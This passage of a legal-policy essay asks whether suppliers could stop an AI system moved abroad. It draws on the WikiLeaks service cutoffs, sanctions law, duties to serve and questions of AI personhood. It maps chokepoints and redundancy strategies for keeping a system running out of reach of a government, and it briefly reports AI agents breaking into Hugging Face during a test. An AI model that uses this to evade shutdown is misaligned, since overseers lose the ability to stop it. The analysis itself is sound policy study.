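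WikiLeaks also had its own files to move to another host, whereas Anthropic's customers had no copy of Fable 5 and could only switch to another model. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to an operator who holds the weights and rents machines to run them. Guillou's is closer, because the sanctions applied to him personally, whichever American supplier he tried.

The US government had to go to court to try to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers. In June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off its models first and argue afterwards, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. Officials in 2010 also cited national security, but they were objecting to publication, which American courts protect strongly. Courts usually defer more to the government on sanctions and exports.

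These powers also require a foreign connection. Executive Order 14203 allows sanctions only on foreign persons, and export controls apply to foreign users and destinations. An operator that leaves the United States to escape US law may therefore become easier to sanction.

### What Europe's remedies would replace

The EU's blocking statute is the most direct answer to over-compliance. The EU adopted this regulation in 1996 to protect European companies from American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws named in its annex. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by Al-Haq, a Palestinian group that the United States later sanctioned, explains that the EU could add Executive Order 14203 to the annex.

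The EU's highest court showed in 2021 how this might help a customer. Telekom Deutschland had ended its telecommunications contracts with an Iranian bank that was under American sanctions. The court held that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the sanctions, it must prove it had another motive. If it cannot, a judge can annul the termination, unless keeping the customer would harm the company disproportionately.

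Under this rule a European bank could no longer refuse a judge's transfer simply because of the sanctions. The statute would not restore Guillou's Visa card, because the EU cannot realistically make an American company break American law at home. European banks would also face conflicting demands from the EU and the United States. A bank with a large American business might prefer a European fine, or try to show that obeying the statute would harm it disproportionately.

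In early December 2026 the statute still did not protect the court. The Dutch foreign minister had called it the "nuclear option", and the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, described it as a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reports that on 4 December the EU's justice commissioner again avoided saying whether the Commission would use it. Verfassungsblog suggested in 2025 that the EU was holding back because it feared Washington would sanction the whole court. Washington has since done so, removing that reason to wait. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urges the Commission to act before the temporary licence expires.

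The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act deals with dependence on American cloud companies. The Commission presented it on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, and the European Parliament and the member states must still approve it. It would give public bodies four levels of assurance to apply when they buy cloud or AI services. Level 1 requires only that the data stay on machines in the EU, a requirement that Amazon's Irish server would have met in 2010. Level 2 adds independence from foreign governments and openness about software suppliers. Level 3 requires European ownership and control.

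The proposal was partly a response to a different concern, the disclosure of data. A 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, can oblige American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Microsoft's representatives told a French hearing that they could not rule this out. European ownership would help against both disclosure and withdrawal of service, since the American government could not directly order the provider to do either. But the rules are for public bodies, so a private operator would have to find such a provider itself. The provider might also do more than the law required to protect its American business, as the judges' banks did, unless the blocking statute stopped it. It would still need chips, most of which are American designs, and it could not offer a model like Fable 5 if the developer was forbidden to supply it.

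American companies sell a third kind of remedy, known as "sovereign" cloud. Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, describes products that Microsoft announced in October. One lets customers keep their main encryption keys in hardware they own. Customers then rely less on Microsoft to keep their data secret, because the company would find it much harder to hand over readable files without the keys. However, holding the keys does not keep the service running if Microsoft closes the account.

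Microsoft also supports systems that run without a connection to its own network. This protects better against a sudden cut-off, because the company cannot switch off a machine it cannot reach. The customer would still eventually need security fixes, replacement parts and new software licences. If the customer were under American sanctions, Microsoft could supply these only with the Treasury's permission.

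## Does the lesson hold for an AI system moved abroad?

A relocated AI system is one whose weights and operation have moved to another country to gain the protection of its law. The events of 2010 are a guide to such a system only if it depends on its suppliers as WikiLeaks did. A foreign company cannot switch off a disconnected machine in a friendly country, but the machine still needs electricity, repairs and someone to pay for both. No operator has publicly moved a system this way, so the evidence has to come from a publisher, a judge and the businesses that lost Fable 5 for 19 days.

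### What the host country could protect

The most ambitious protection would be a legal status for the system itself, so that it could own property, make contracts or go to court over its own deletion. No country appears to offer this. Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but this was publicity, and no law giving the robot rights followed. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) explains that AI systems are not legal persons in the United States either. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that stop judges from recognising them as such.

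Argentina has come closest. In May 2026 President Javier Milei submitted a bill to create a corporate category for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). One of the new forms, the "automated company", would need no employees for ordinary operations, and the original text did not require a responsible human. Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, reports that experts considered the bill unprecedented worldwide. One of them, Oscar Soria of the think tank The Common Initiative, called giving legal personality to an autonomous AI irresponsible and dangerous.

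In August the government's allies backed away from automated companies without human participation. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said that a person or company would have to answer for each automated company, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The final wording had not been settled, and the bill was still in committee in late September.

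Pessarini overstates the bill by describing it as giving legal personality to AI. The company would be the legal person, as companies already are, and an AI system would run it. The company could own the weights of the model that ran it, and could sue a supplier. But the law would be protecting the company's property, not giving the model a right to keep running. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which argues against AI personhood, says Delaware is exploring something similar, a single-member company run entirely by an AI agent.

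Almost every country already protects ordinary property and contract rights, so an operator needs no new law for these. Police would act against someone who broke in and smashed the machines, and a court could hold a local supplier to its contract, as Icelandic judges did with Valitor.

For an operator worried about one particular government, the most useful protection might be the host country's refusal to enforce a foreign deletion order. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models developed with its users' photos. The commission could not have sent its own officers to erase a copy in another country. A host country could often give this protection by doing nothing, because courts generally do not enforce another state's penal or regulatory orders unless a treaty or local law requires it.

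These protections limit what courts, police and other people in the host country may do to the system, but they do not provide it with chips or electricity. Even with legal status, the system would still depend on suppliers. Alexander and Caviola treat this dependence as a possible advantage, because a judge could punish a lawbreaking AI person by barring it from computing power.

### The argument in four premises

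The argument that companies could still stop a relocated system has four premises:

1. A running AI system needs services from others.
2. Some of those suppliers answer to foreign governments or depend on foreign markets.
3. The host country's law seldom compels them to continue.
4. Suppliers withdraw when a customer costs them more than it is worth.

If all four are true, a relocated system can lose services it needs without anyone breaking the host country's law, but it won't necessarily stop running. The premises were true of WikiLeaks, which lost one supplier after another but stayed online almost throughout because other companies replaced them. To show that a system would stop, the argument must also identify a chokepoint, a service that is hard to replace. For WikiLeaks, card payments were a chokepoint, while hosting was easier to replace. An AI system might have different chokepoints.

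### A stored file and a running model

How much a model needs from others depends on whether it is running. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. It fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second can copy it in a little over two hours. After that, someone only has to keep the drive safe and occasionally check that it still works.

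To run the model, a computer has to keep those numbers in fast memory close to its processors. High-end AI chips of 2024 each had roughly 80 to 200 gigabytes of this memory, so one working copy would need 5 to 13 chips. A server with eight chips costs several hundred thousand dollars and can draw about 10 kilowatts. A service with many users needs far more servers.

A running system depends on at least six services, and their loss would take effect at very different speeds.

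| Service | When its loss would stop the system |
|---|---|
| Computing space, rented or in someone else's building | Within minutes if the supplier closes the account or cuts the power |
| Electricity | At once, or when the backup fuel runs out |
| Network connection | At once for outside users, although the model could still run |
| Banking | When unpaid suppliers lose patience, probably weeks or months |
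| Software support | Gradually, as faults and security holes accumulate |
| Repairs and replacement chips | As the existing machines fail, probably over years |

While training its Llama 3 model on a cluster of 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by hardware. That is about one every three hours for the cluster, but only one every six years for each chip. At the same rate, a server with eight chips would be interrupted about every nine months, and a restart would often fix the problem. A small system could therefore keep running for a long time under a ban on new chips, while a very large one would need spare parts almost immediately.

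An AI system therefore clearly needs services from others while it is running, but hardly needs them while it is only stored. Even when the system is running, an operator who owns the building, the machines and a power supply depends on others much less in any given week than one who rents everything.

### Whom the suppliers answer to

For rented computing, the evidence of foreign dependence is strong. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives each large company's share of that spending, as estimated by the research firm Synergy. Grouped by nationality, the shares look like this:

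| Home country | Companies and shares | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4%, SpaceX 3%, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each, five others about 1% each | 79% |
| China | Alibaba 4%, six others about 1% each | 10% |
| Germany | SAP about 1% | 1% |
| Various | Smaller companies | 10% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61 percent of the cloud market. Their share had risen from 61 to 63 percent over the two years to late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has since fallen back. The fall does little to reassure a customer who fears an American order, because the newcomers include two American companies, SpaceX and Anthropic. European cloud companies are growing but are still a fraction of the size of the big three, according to Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms really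 replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026).

Economists often measure market concentration by adding the squares of each company's percentage share. The cloud market scores about 1,360, below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines, so an ordinary customer has a choice of suppliers. But if a single order from Washington could stop all the American companies from serving a particular customer, they count as one supplier for that customer, and the score rises to about 6,260.

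These shares measure business spending, which is an imperfect guide to where someone could run a large AI model. They leave out computers that companies and governments own and use themselves. A small provider with a few hundred suitable chips could also be enough for one operator, even if it hardly appears in the statistics.

AI chips come from fewer suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, had 80 percent or more of sales by most industry estimates in 2024 and 2025. Its main rivals outside China, including AMD, Google and Amazon, are also American. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of these companies' advanced chips, using a type of machine that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. A government that wanted to block new chips could put pressure on the chip designers, TSMC or ASML.

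Unlike a cloud account, a chip requires the supplier's agreement only once, at the time of sale. Ordinary AI chips do not stop working because their maker disapproves of the owner. A ban on chip sales would therefore keep a relocated system from growing long before it stopped the system from running.

Local suppliers can also depend on foreign markets. The Italian bank that closed the UN expert's account was subject to Italian law and had no American order to obey. A local data centre with American customers, lenders or software might be just as cautious.

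### What would make a supplier stay

Host-country law requires suppliers to serve customers more often than the argument's third premise might suggest, though mostly the less important suppliers. In many countries an electricity company must supply any customer who pays and follows the technical rules, and telephone and network companies sometimes have similar duties. Cloud companies, chip sellers and software firms usually have no such duty unless they have signed a contract that limits their right to leave.

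Enforcing a contract may also take too long. DataCell had a good contract, and it still took 22 months and two courts to reopen the card gateway. WikiLeaks could publish during that time, but an AI system without its computers would be off until the case ended, unless a judge ordered the supplier to continue in the meantime. The Icelandic order was also effective partly because Valitor was in Iceland. A host country's judge has little power over a chip seller with no office or property there.

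The premise that suppliers drop expensive customers may be weaker for an AI operator, which would bring in much more revenue than WikiLeaks did. OVH took in less than 150 euros for the WikiLeaks server. An operator running a large model might spend millions of dollars a year.

But the supplier also has to consider its other business. Suppose a cloud company makes a profit of $10 million a year from the operator and $1 billion from American customers. If its managers think keeping the operator is more than 1 percent likely to cost them a year of that American profit, they do better to drop the operator. For a company with only $20 million of American profit, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent. A global supplier can therefore have reason to drop even a rich customer over a small risk, while a local supplier with little foreign business can accept a much larger one.

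This calculation leaves out contract damages, reputation and principle. OVH kept hosting WikiLeaks for almost no revenue, under open pressure from a French minister, and Bahnhof and EasyDNS also accepted the trouble that came with serving it. Suppliers often drop a customer that causes more trouble than it is worth, but their managers don't all weigh the same things when they decide that.

### Four imagined cases

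The premises apply much more strongly to some arrangements than to others. In all four cases below, suppose that the host country's law forbids anyone there from seizing or deleting the system.

| Case | Who outside the host country could stop it | How fast | What would be left |
|---|---|---|---|
| System rented from a foreign cloud company | The company, or the company's government | Minutes to days | Weights, if the operator has another copy |
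| Domestic host using imported chips | Nobody directly, but foreign banks, sellers and officials could press the host | Months to years, or much sooner if the host gives in | Weights and machines |
| System run by the host state | Nobody directly, but other states could press the government | Years, or as soon as the government changes its mind | Weights and machines |
| Weights kept in storage | Nobody, short of theft or force | Does not apply | Weights, but no working system |

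The operator who rents from a foreign cloud company has moved the least, because the company can still close the account from abroad, as Amazon did with WikiLeaks' Irish server. If the only copy of the weights is in that account, the operator may lose access to them too. The lesson of 2010 applies most directly to this case. The operator may be worse off than WikiLeaks was, because a government order could rule out most replacement hosts at the same time.

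If the host is domestic and the chips are imported, no foreign company controls the machines. Foreigners would have to act through the host's bank, its other customers or its need for new equipment. Their success would depend mostly on the host. A company like Bahnhof might carry on for years with ageing chips, while one like SiteGround might give up over a threat that had not materialised. In this case host-country protection matters a good deal, because it prevents a local seizure, the quickest way to stop the system, and leaves only slow or uncertain ways.

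A host state that runs the system itself can use taxes to pay for the building, electricity and network. It can also pass laws to stop its own companies from acting against the system. Foreign governments can still refuse to sell it chips, or offer the host something it wants more than the system. Assange's case shows that a host can withdraw its protection. Ecuador granted him asylum in August 2012 and sheltered him in its London embassy, which British police could not enter without permission. In April 2019, after almost seven years and under a different president, Ecuador withdrew the asylum and invited the police in.

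Stored weights are the easiest to protect, because the host country has to do little more than refuse to enforce a foreign deletion order. But the system does no work while it is in storage, so an opponent who only wanted to stop its activity would already have succeeded.

### A rough calculation

Small risks from many suppliers add up. Suppose that a system needs all six services in the earlier table, that each comes from one supplier, and that each supplier has a 90 percent chance of continuing for the next year. These numbers are only illustrative. If the suppliers decide independently, the chance that all six continue is

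0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, or 53 percent.

The operator then has only a slightly better than even chance of getting through the year without losing a necessary service, even though each supplier looks reliable on its own.

Now suppose each service has two interchangeable suppliers. The operator loses a service only if both leave, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The chance of keeping all six services is therefore 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94, so the spare suppliers reduce the risk of failure from 47 percent to 6 percent.

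This works only while the suppliers leave for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance of one event, such as a sanctions listing, that removes all the suppliers together. The system gets through the year only if that event does not happen and the ordinary risks do not stop it either:

0.8 × 0.94 ≈ 0.75, or 75 percent.

A third supplier for every service would raise the chance of a year without a failure only to about 79.5 percent, and adding more suppliers could never raise it above 80. Halving the chance of the common event would raise it to 85 percent. So once an operator has some spare capacity, reducing the shared risk helps much more than adding suppliers. If the odds stayed at 75 percent every year, the chance of five years without a failure would be about 24 percent.

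The suppliers' decisions in 2010 were probably not independent. Amazon acted before Lieberman called on other companies to do the same, and Visa withdrew a day after Mastercard. But assuming that one event would remove every supplier is also extreme. If the event removed only one of the two suppliers of each service, the system would still have a 53 percent chance in the bad year, and the overall figure would be about 86 percent.

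The calculation also counts any loss of a necessary service, however short, as a failure. By that standard WikiLeaks failed on 2 December, when it lost its only DNS operator, although it had a substitute address about six hours later. For an AI system, the time needed to find new computers could matter more than the chance of losing the old ones.

### Four objections

WikiLeaks' survival is good evidence that an AI system's weights would survive, but weak evidence that the service would keep running. WikiLeaks survived partly because volunteers could host mirrors of its site on spare web space, and a copy was almost as good as the original. A volunteer can store a large model's weights just as easily, but few have the hardware to run it. The Wau Holland Foundation spent about 60,000 euros on hardware for WikiLeaks in 2010, which would not buy one server with eight high-end AI chips.

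The same distinction limits a second objection, that many people already hold copies of open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Nobody could realistically delete a popular one, and it would not need a host country's protection to survive. Its users would not depend on a single operator either, since thousands of people could run separate copies. The argument from suppliers therefore fails almost completely for a small model that fits on a home computer. It is stronger for a large model with secret weights, or for a particular service whose users want it to stay available at a known address.

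Huawei and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, and the Chinese cloud companies in Synergy's figures could offer an operator computing power that American officials do not control. This would greatly reduce the chance that one American order removed every supplier, but might not eliminate it. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, since the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology. A customer in a country that trades heavily with the United States might take that warning seriously. The operator would also become dependent on the Chinese government, which has its own export controls and its own views about what an AI system should be allowed to say.

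The hardest objection to answer is that a state could itself be the provider. A rich state with its own data centres and a large stock of chips could keep a system running for years even if every foreign supplier objected. For such a host, the four-premise argument supports only a prediction about growth and eventual decay. But few countries are in this position, and those that are may have little reason to protect a foreign operator's system if doing so means a quarrel with their trading partners. The argument is much stronger when applied to a small country that offers good laws and expects private companies to supply the rest.

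Together, the objections narrow the claim. Withdrawing service could quickly stop a large system that runs on foreign companies' machines. It could slow or wear down a system with a willing local host, but it probably could not destroy the weights if the operator had kept a copy.

### If the system had interests

Most of these ways of stopping a system leave its weights intact. That matters to the owner and the users, but it can matter to the system only if the system has interests of its own, and nobody has established that any AI system does. Hoel and Aguirre argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind to make them persons. Other researchers think AI consciousness is possible, now or later. We can still compare suspension with deletion on the assumption that a system has interests.

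Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, ask how US law should treat hypothetical future systems that qualify as persons with a right to continued existence. They do not seek such rights for current systems. Several prominent figures in AI safety, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, oppose AI rights because they fear these would make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon answer that the law already balances rights against each other. They argue that permanent deletion would be hard to reconcile with a right to exist, but that a reversible suspension that stores the system's weights and state would be lawful in almost every case where safety required it, provided someone regularly reviewed whether it was still necessary.

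Every copy of a model has the same weights, but each running copy also has its own state. The state is what that copy has built up since it started, such as the text it is working on and any memory of earlier tasks. If someone stores both the weights and the state, the system can resume exactly where it stopped. If only the weights survive, a new copy can start, but the old copy's state is lost.

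Many philosophers think that death harms people mainly by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. On that view, if the system's existence was good for it, deleting the last copy would deprive it of the rest of that existence, while suspending it with its state intact would only delay the rest. The system would presumably not experience the gap, just as a person does not experience dreamless sleep. It might still lose something if, by the time it resumed, its work had become pointless or the people it had dealt with were gone.

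This is complicated by the fact that an AI system can be copied, whereas a river, as Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* points out, is singular. If a supplier shuts down one of a thousand identical copies, it is unclear whether anything has lost its future. Someone who thinks the interests belong to the model as a whole will say that nothing has, since the model is still running elsewhere. Someone who thinks each running copy has its own interests will regard the loss of its state as something close to a death, even though the weights are safe on other machines. Neither the law nor the science of consciousness currently settles which view is right.

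A supplier's withdrawal of service also differs from the suspension that Alexander and Simon describe. Their off-switch saves the system's state, and a review can end the suspension. A cloud company that closes an account has no general duty to save the state or review the decision. EveryDNS gave WikiLeaks 24 hours' notice, while Valitor closed the card gateway without notice. With a day's warning, an operator could probably save a system's state. Without warning, the state might be lost even if the weights were safe, and the system would then be partly suspended and partly deleted.

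The length of the suspension matters too. Storage costs so little that a file could wait for decades, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But a system that nobody ever restarts loses as much of its future as a deleted one. The stored copy is valuable to the system only if there is a real chance that someone will run it again, and for a system that has lost its suppliers, that requires a company willing to provide the machines.

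## Should providers have to keep serving a lawful AI system?

An AI system that has lost its suppliers stays off until a company agrees to provide machines, and in most countries companies are free to refuse. A host country could change this in three ways. It could require suppliers to serve every lawful customer. It could let them withdraw only after giving notice and reasons and allowing an appeal. Or it could supply the service itself. All three have precedents, which suggest how much each measure would have helped WikiLeaks.

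### A duty to serve

English law has long required some businesses, known as common carriers, to accept any customer who pays and behaves. AEI's *Should Platforms Be Treated as Common Carriers?* traces the idea to the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale and to *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810). The judges in that case accepted freedom of contract as the general rule but made an exception for a London dock company with a monopoly on storing certain imported wines. Their concern was similar to the worry about chokepoints.

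American law later imposed similar duties on railways and telephone companies. A phone company cannot cut off a group because it dislikes the group's opinions, a restriction that a post on Reason calls "a valuable feature of our regulatory system". *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, a paper published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for regulating Amazon, Google and Facebook as public utilities.

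The duty to serve always had exceptions. The law professor Sitaraman finds in *Deplatforming* that American carriers and utilities could generally refuse people who did not pay, overloaded the service or harmed others. They generally could not refuse someone for holding unpopular political beliefs, or to gain a commercial advantage. Regulators also checked whether the stated reason was the real one. In 1922 a pipeline company claimed that small batches of oil would contaminate larger ones. The Interstate Commerce Commission rejected this excuse after noticing that the same interests controlled the pipeline and its biggest customer.

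Under such a duty, Amazon would have had to show that hosting the cables endangered people. EveryDNS could have cited the burden on its other customers, a traditional reason for refusing service, but would have had to produce measurements of the attacks. Visa and Mastercard would have had the most trouble justifying their refusal, because protecting a brand is not among the usual reasons. A duty to serve would therefore have helped WikiLeaks most with payments, where it had the fewest alternatives. The duty would also have gone further than the Icelandic judgment, which depended on a signed contract.

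Benkler proposed a modern version in 2011. A provider would have to keep serving a customer unless the customer had clearly broken the contract or the provider had a serious need to stop. He thought courts could develop this rule from the duty of good faith that American law already implies in contracts. A company under pressure could then tell a senator or angry customers that it had to continue until a court ordered otherwise. Benkler expected this answer to prevent most withdrawals of service without many lawsuits.

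A later case suggests that existing contract law is a weak basis for such a duty. In January 2021, four days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, over posts that encouraged violence. Amazon gave about a day's notice, and Parler argued that its contract allowed 30 days to correct a breach. But according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the next clause let Amazon end the contract immediately in the same circumstances. Parler did not deny that some posts broke Amazon's rules, and the judge, Barbara Rothstein, refused to order Amazon to restore the service. WikiLeaks might have done better, since it disputed breaking any rule, but it would have faced similarly broad terms.

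A host country can impose a duty to serve only on companies that do business there, and a foreign cloud company could avoid the duty by closing its local office. A duty in the company's home country would be easier to enforce, but the operator would have to go to court there. Benkler points out that organisations that move between jurisdictions, as WikiLeaks did, may not want to sue because doing so could expose them to the court's power. An operator that had moved abroad to escape that court would have even more reason not to sue.

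### Notice, reasons and an appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) leaves companies much freer. A host may close an account because it thinks the customer's material is illegal or breaks its terms. But it must tell the customer which facts it relied on, which law or contract term it applied, and how to challenge the decision. This explanation is due only when the restriction begins, so the customer has no right to advance notice. Cloud companies count as hosts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

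If the act had applied in 2010 and the customers had been in the EU, the companies that withdrew would have had quite different obligations.

| Company | Category under the act | What it would have owed the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Host | A statement of reasons |
| Apple | Online platform | Reasons, a free complaint procedure and access to an outside dispute body |
| EveryDNS | "Mere conduit", a carrier of data | No statement of reasons |
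| PayPal, Visa and Mastercard | None, for their payment services | Nothing |

Apple would have had obligations to the developer of the WikiLeaks app, not to WikiLeaks. The outside body normally has up to 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind the company.

The act would have required Amazon to explain itself at once, but Amazon would probably have given the same explanation it eventually published. It denied that the Senate inquiry influenced its decision, so it would hardly have listed the inquiry among the facts it relied on. Requiring a statement of reasons makes it easier to challenge a provider's bad reasons when they are stated, but does little to reveal any that the provider hides.

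The act also requires intermediaries to apply their content rules proportionately, with regard for customers' freedom of expression. This requirement might have helped WikiLeaks more, because a European judge could have asked why Amazon needed to remove the whole site if only some cables were dangerous.

The act has a serious gap for AI operators. A host must give reasons when it objects to the customer's information, but a host that dropped an operator because it feared attacks or the loss of American business would apparently owe no statement of reasons.

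The act probably reaches foreign suppliers better than a national duty to serve would. It covers services offered to customers in the EU wherever the provider is based, and a provider with no EU office must appoint a representative there whom the authorities can hold liable. A small host country could copy these rules, but a global cloud company that would accept some paperwork to keep its European customers might stop selling in a country where it has very few.

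### The state as supplier

The right to a basic bank account is the nearest precedent for a duty on the state. *Directive 2014/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires member states to ensure that every consumer living legally in the EU can open one. Ordinary banks usually provide the account, and they may close it only for limited reasons, such as deliberate illegal use or two years without a transaction. The right belongs to consumers, so neither WikiLeaks nor a company running an AI system could claim it.

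Switzerland comes closer to supplying the service itself. Its law requires PostFinance, the bank of the state-owned postal service, to handle domestic payments in Swiss francs for residents and for organisations with a registered office in the country. PostFinance closed Assange's account in 2010.

In March 2026 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled that this duty required PostFinance to keep a customer who was under foreign sanctions. According to LALIVE's *PostFinance's public service duty* (2026), he was a Russian citizen living in Switzerland whom the United States and Britain had sanctioned but Switzerland had not. He wanted to make domestic payments of up to 15,000 francs a month. PostFinance said that opening an account for a high-risk customer took four hours of checks, against 18 minutes for an ordinary one, and that monitoring it took more than five hours a year. The court replied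 that the bank should have compared him with other high-risk customers. It also accepted that the American authorities were unlikely to take an interest in a small account in francs.

This ruling is the best evidence that a host country can stop a local company from over-complying with foreign sanctions. But Mondaq's *Swiss Supreme Court denies PostFinance debanking* warns against applying it to commercial banks, which do not have PostFinance's duty. The court upheld a refusal by PostFinance in another case the same day. CDBF's *PostFinance is obliged to maintain the customer relationship* says that larger sums might have changed the result, because they would be more likely to attract American attention.

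The ruling also casts doubt on Benkler's hope that a duty to serve would prevent most of the harm by itself, because a company with a clear duty may still prefer to be sued. The Russian customer applied for his account in 2022 and did not win until 2026. Swissinfo reports that PostFinance closed the account of the billionaire Viktor Vekselberg in 2018, and that he too had to go to the highest court.

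A guaranteed account would have done little for WikiLeaks, which could already receive bank transfers but needed card payments.

An AI operator would need something like a public data centre that had to accept every lawful customer. Foreign cloud companies could not close the operator's account there, though the state would still have to buy chips from abroad. The EU's cloud proposals would not give private operators a right to computing power. Cost is a bigger obstacle. A basic bank account takes a few hours of staff work to provide, which is far less expensive than a server for a large model. A state would have to ration its machines, and its officials could turn down an unpopular operator much as a company might.

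### Why a judge should have a say

A supplier can shut down a system that the host country's courts would protect, without having to prove anything. American limits on official pressure do not prevent this, because they bind only officials. A duty to serve, or at least a right of appeal, would bring the supplier's decision before a judge.

Some companies might welcome a legal duty to keep serving lawful AI systems, because it would let a nervous company answer, as OVH and SWITCH did, that the courts should decide. The argument for such a duty is strongest for services like card payments, where two networks controlled nearly the whole European market. It is weaker for computing, unless many cloud companies refuse the same customer together.

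If some AI systems have morally important interests, a provider that withdraws service could also harm the system itself. The usual legal remedies are not designed for this. Parler admitted that money could make up for much of its loss, but damages paid to an operator would not help a system whose state had been lost. The system also cannot rely on its operator to protect it, because the operator might stop paying, or accept a settlement and abandon the system.

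But even if a system has an interest in continuing, it does not follow that one company must run it indefinitely. The argument better supports a smaller duty to keep the weights and saved state for a fixed period after service ends. A parliament could require this without deciding whether any AI system has interests, because protecting the operator's property is reason enough.

### Why a provider should be able to stop

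The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects companies' freedom to conduct a business, which includes choosing whom to do business with. Under the Telekom Deutschland ruling, judges who limit this freedom must weigh how likely the company is to lose money and how much. The German court that referred the case said half of the group's turnover was at stake, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-124/20 / Judgment* (2021). Few customers are worth that risk, and it is hard to justify making a company's employees and owners bear it for a stranger.

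A cloud company is also more involved in its customer's work than the old carriers were. A railway that carries a burglar takes no part in the burglary, but when an AI system commits fraud, the cloud company's machines carry out every step of the calculation. Staff who think a system is doing serious harm have a moral reason to stop running it, even if no court has yet ruled it illegal. In the Parler case, Rothstein rejected "any suggestion that the public interest favors" making Amazon host incendiary speech, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Federal judge refuses Parler's bid to have service restored by Amazon*.

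Attacks create a conflict between customers who have all done nothing wrong. If EveryDNS was right about the attacks, a duty to keep serving WikiLeaks would have protected one lawful customer but put all the others at risk. A fairer rule would require the provider to offer separate machines, as EasyDNS did, at the customer's expense. The provider could drop the customer if that failed or if the customer refused to pay. The Swiss court's approach would be useful too, because a judge could compare the cost with that of serving other frequently attacked customers. Attackers with enough machines could still get a customer removed.

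The most important argument for letting providers withdraw service is safety. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. A provider that discovers such an attack coming from its machines can stop it in minutes, while even an urgent court hearing could take days. A provider may also learn that a paying customer stole the system's weights, or that a court has validly ordered the system to stop. If the host country's law forbids its own officials to switch a system off, a supplier might be the only party able to do so.

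The rules for basic bank accounts suggest a compromise. A bank must give two months' notice before closing an account for most reasons, but can close it immediately if the customer has deliberately used it for something illegal. A cloud company could similarly suspend an AI system at once if it had good evidence of danger or theft, or a valid order. It would have to save a copy of the system and justify the suspension to a judge within days. If it wanted to stop hosting the system for commercial or reputational reasons, it would have to give the operator enough notice to move.

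Some companies would probably describe an embarrassing customer as a dangerous one. The pipeline decision of 1922 shows that a regulator can recognize such an excuse, but the regulator would need technical evidence and people able to assess it. Sitaraman argues that cutting off a whole customer is much more serious than removing one item, so he wants sound evidence before the decision and clear conditions for the customer's return. Both safeguards would matter for an AI system, because a provider usually has to suspend it as a whole.

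### When two countries' courts disagree

Suppose a company in country A trains a medical chatbot on 200,000 patients' records, which it took from hospitals without permission. A user who types in a patient's name can often get that patient's diagnosis. After a full trial, a court in A orders the company to delete the weights. By then the company has moved the system to country B, where the law forbids anyone to delete or stop an AI system without an order from B's own courts. The system runs on machines in B that belong to a cloud provider based in A, and A's court orders the provider to stop serving it.

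The cloud company cannot obey both countries. If B imposes an absolute duty to serve, the company will probably break it, because its headquarters and most of its customers are in A. If it did obey B, the patients would suffer.

Benkler proposed that providers continue service unless a court orders otherwise, but he did not specify which country's court. He was writing about American companies, for which the answer was fairly obvious. If an order from any country is enough, B offers very little protection, and a dictator's courts could shut down a system for criticising him. If only orders from B count, the patients' victory in A is useless in B.

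If providers are free to withdraw for any reason, this example turns out well, because the cloud company stops serving the system and the diagnoses stay private. But the company could also drop a system that had only embarrassed ministers in A.

A better rule would let the cloud company suspend the system immediately and give B's court a sealed copy of the weights and state. The court would then have perhaps two weeks to decide whether to recognise the foreign order. It would ask whether the operator had a fair hearing before independent judges, and whether taking the records would also be wrong under B's law. Courts already ask somewhat similar questions about foreign civil judgments. The operator might lose two weeks' income if the order was unjust, but leaving the system running could disclose people's diagnoses, which can't be undone.

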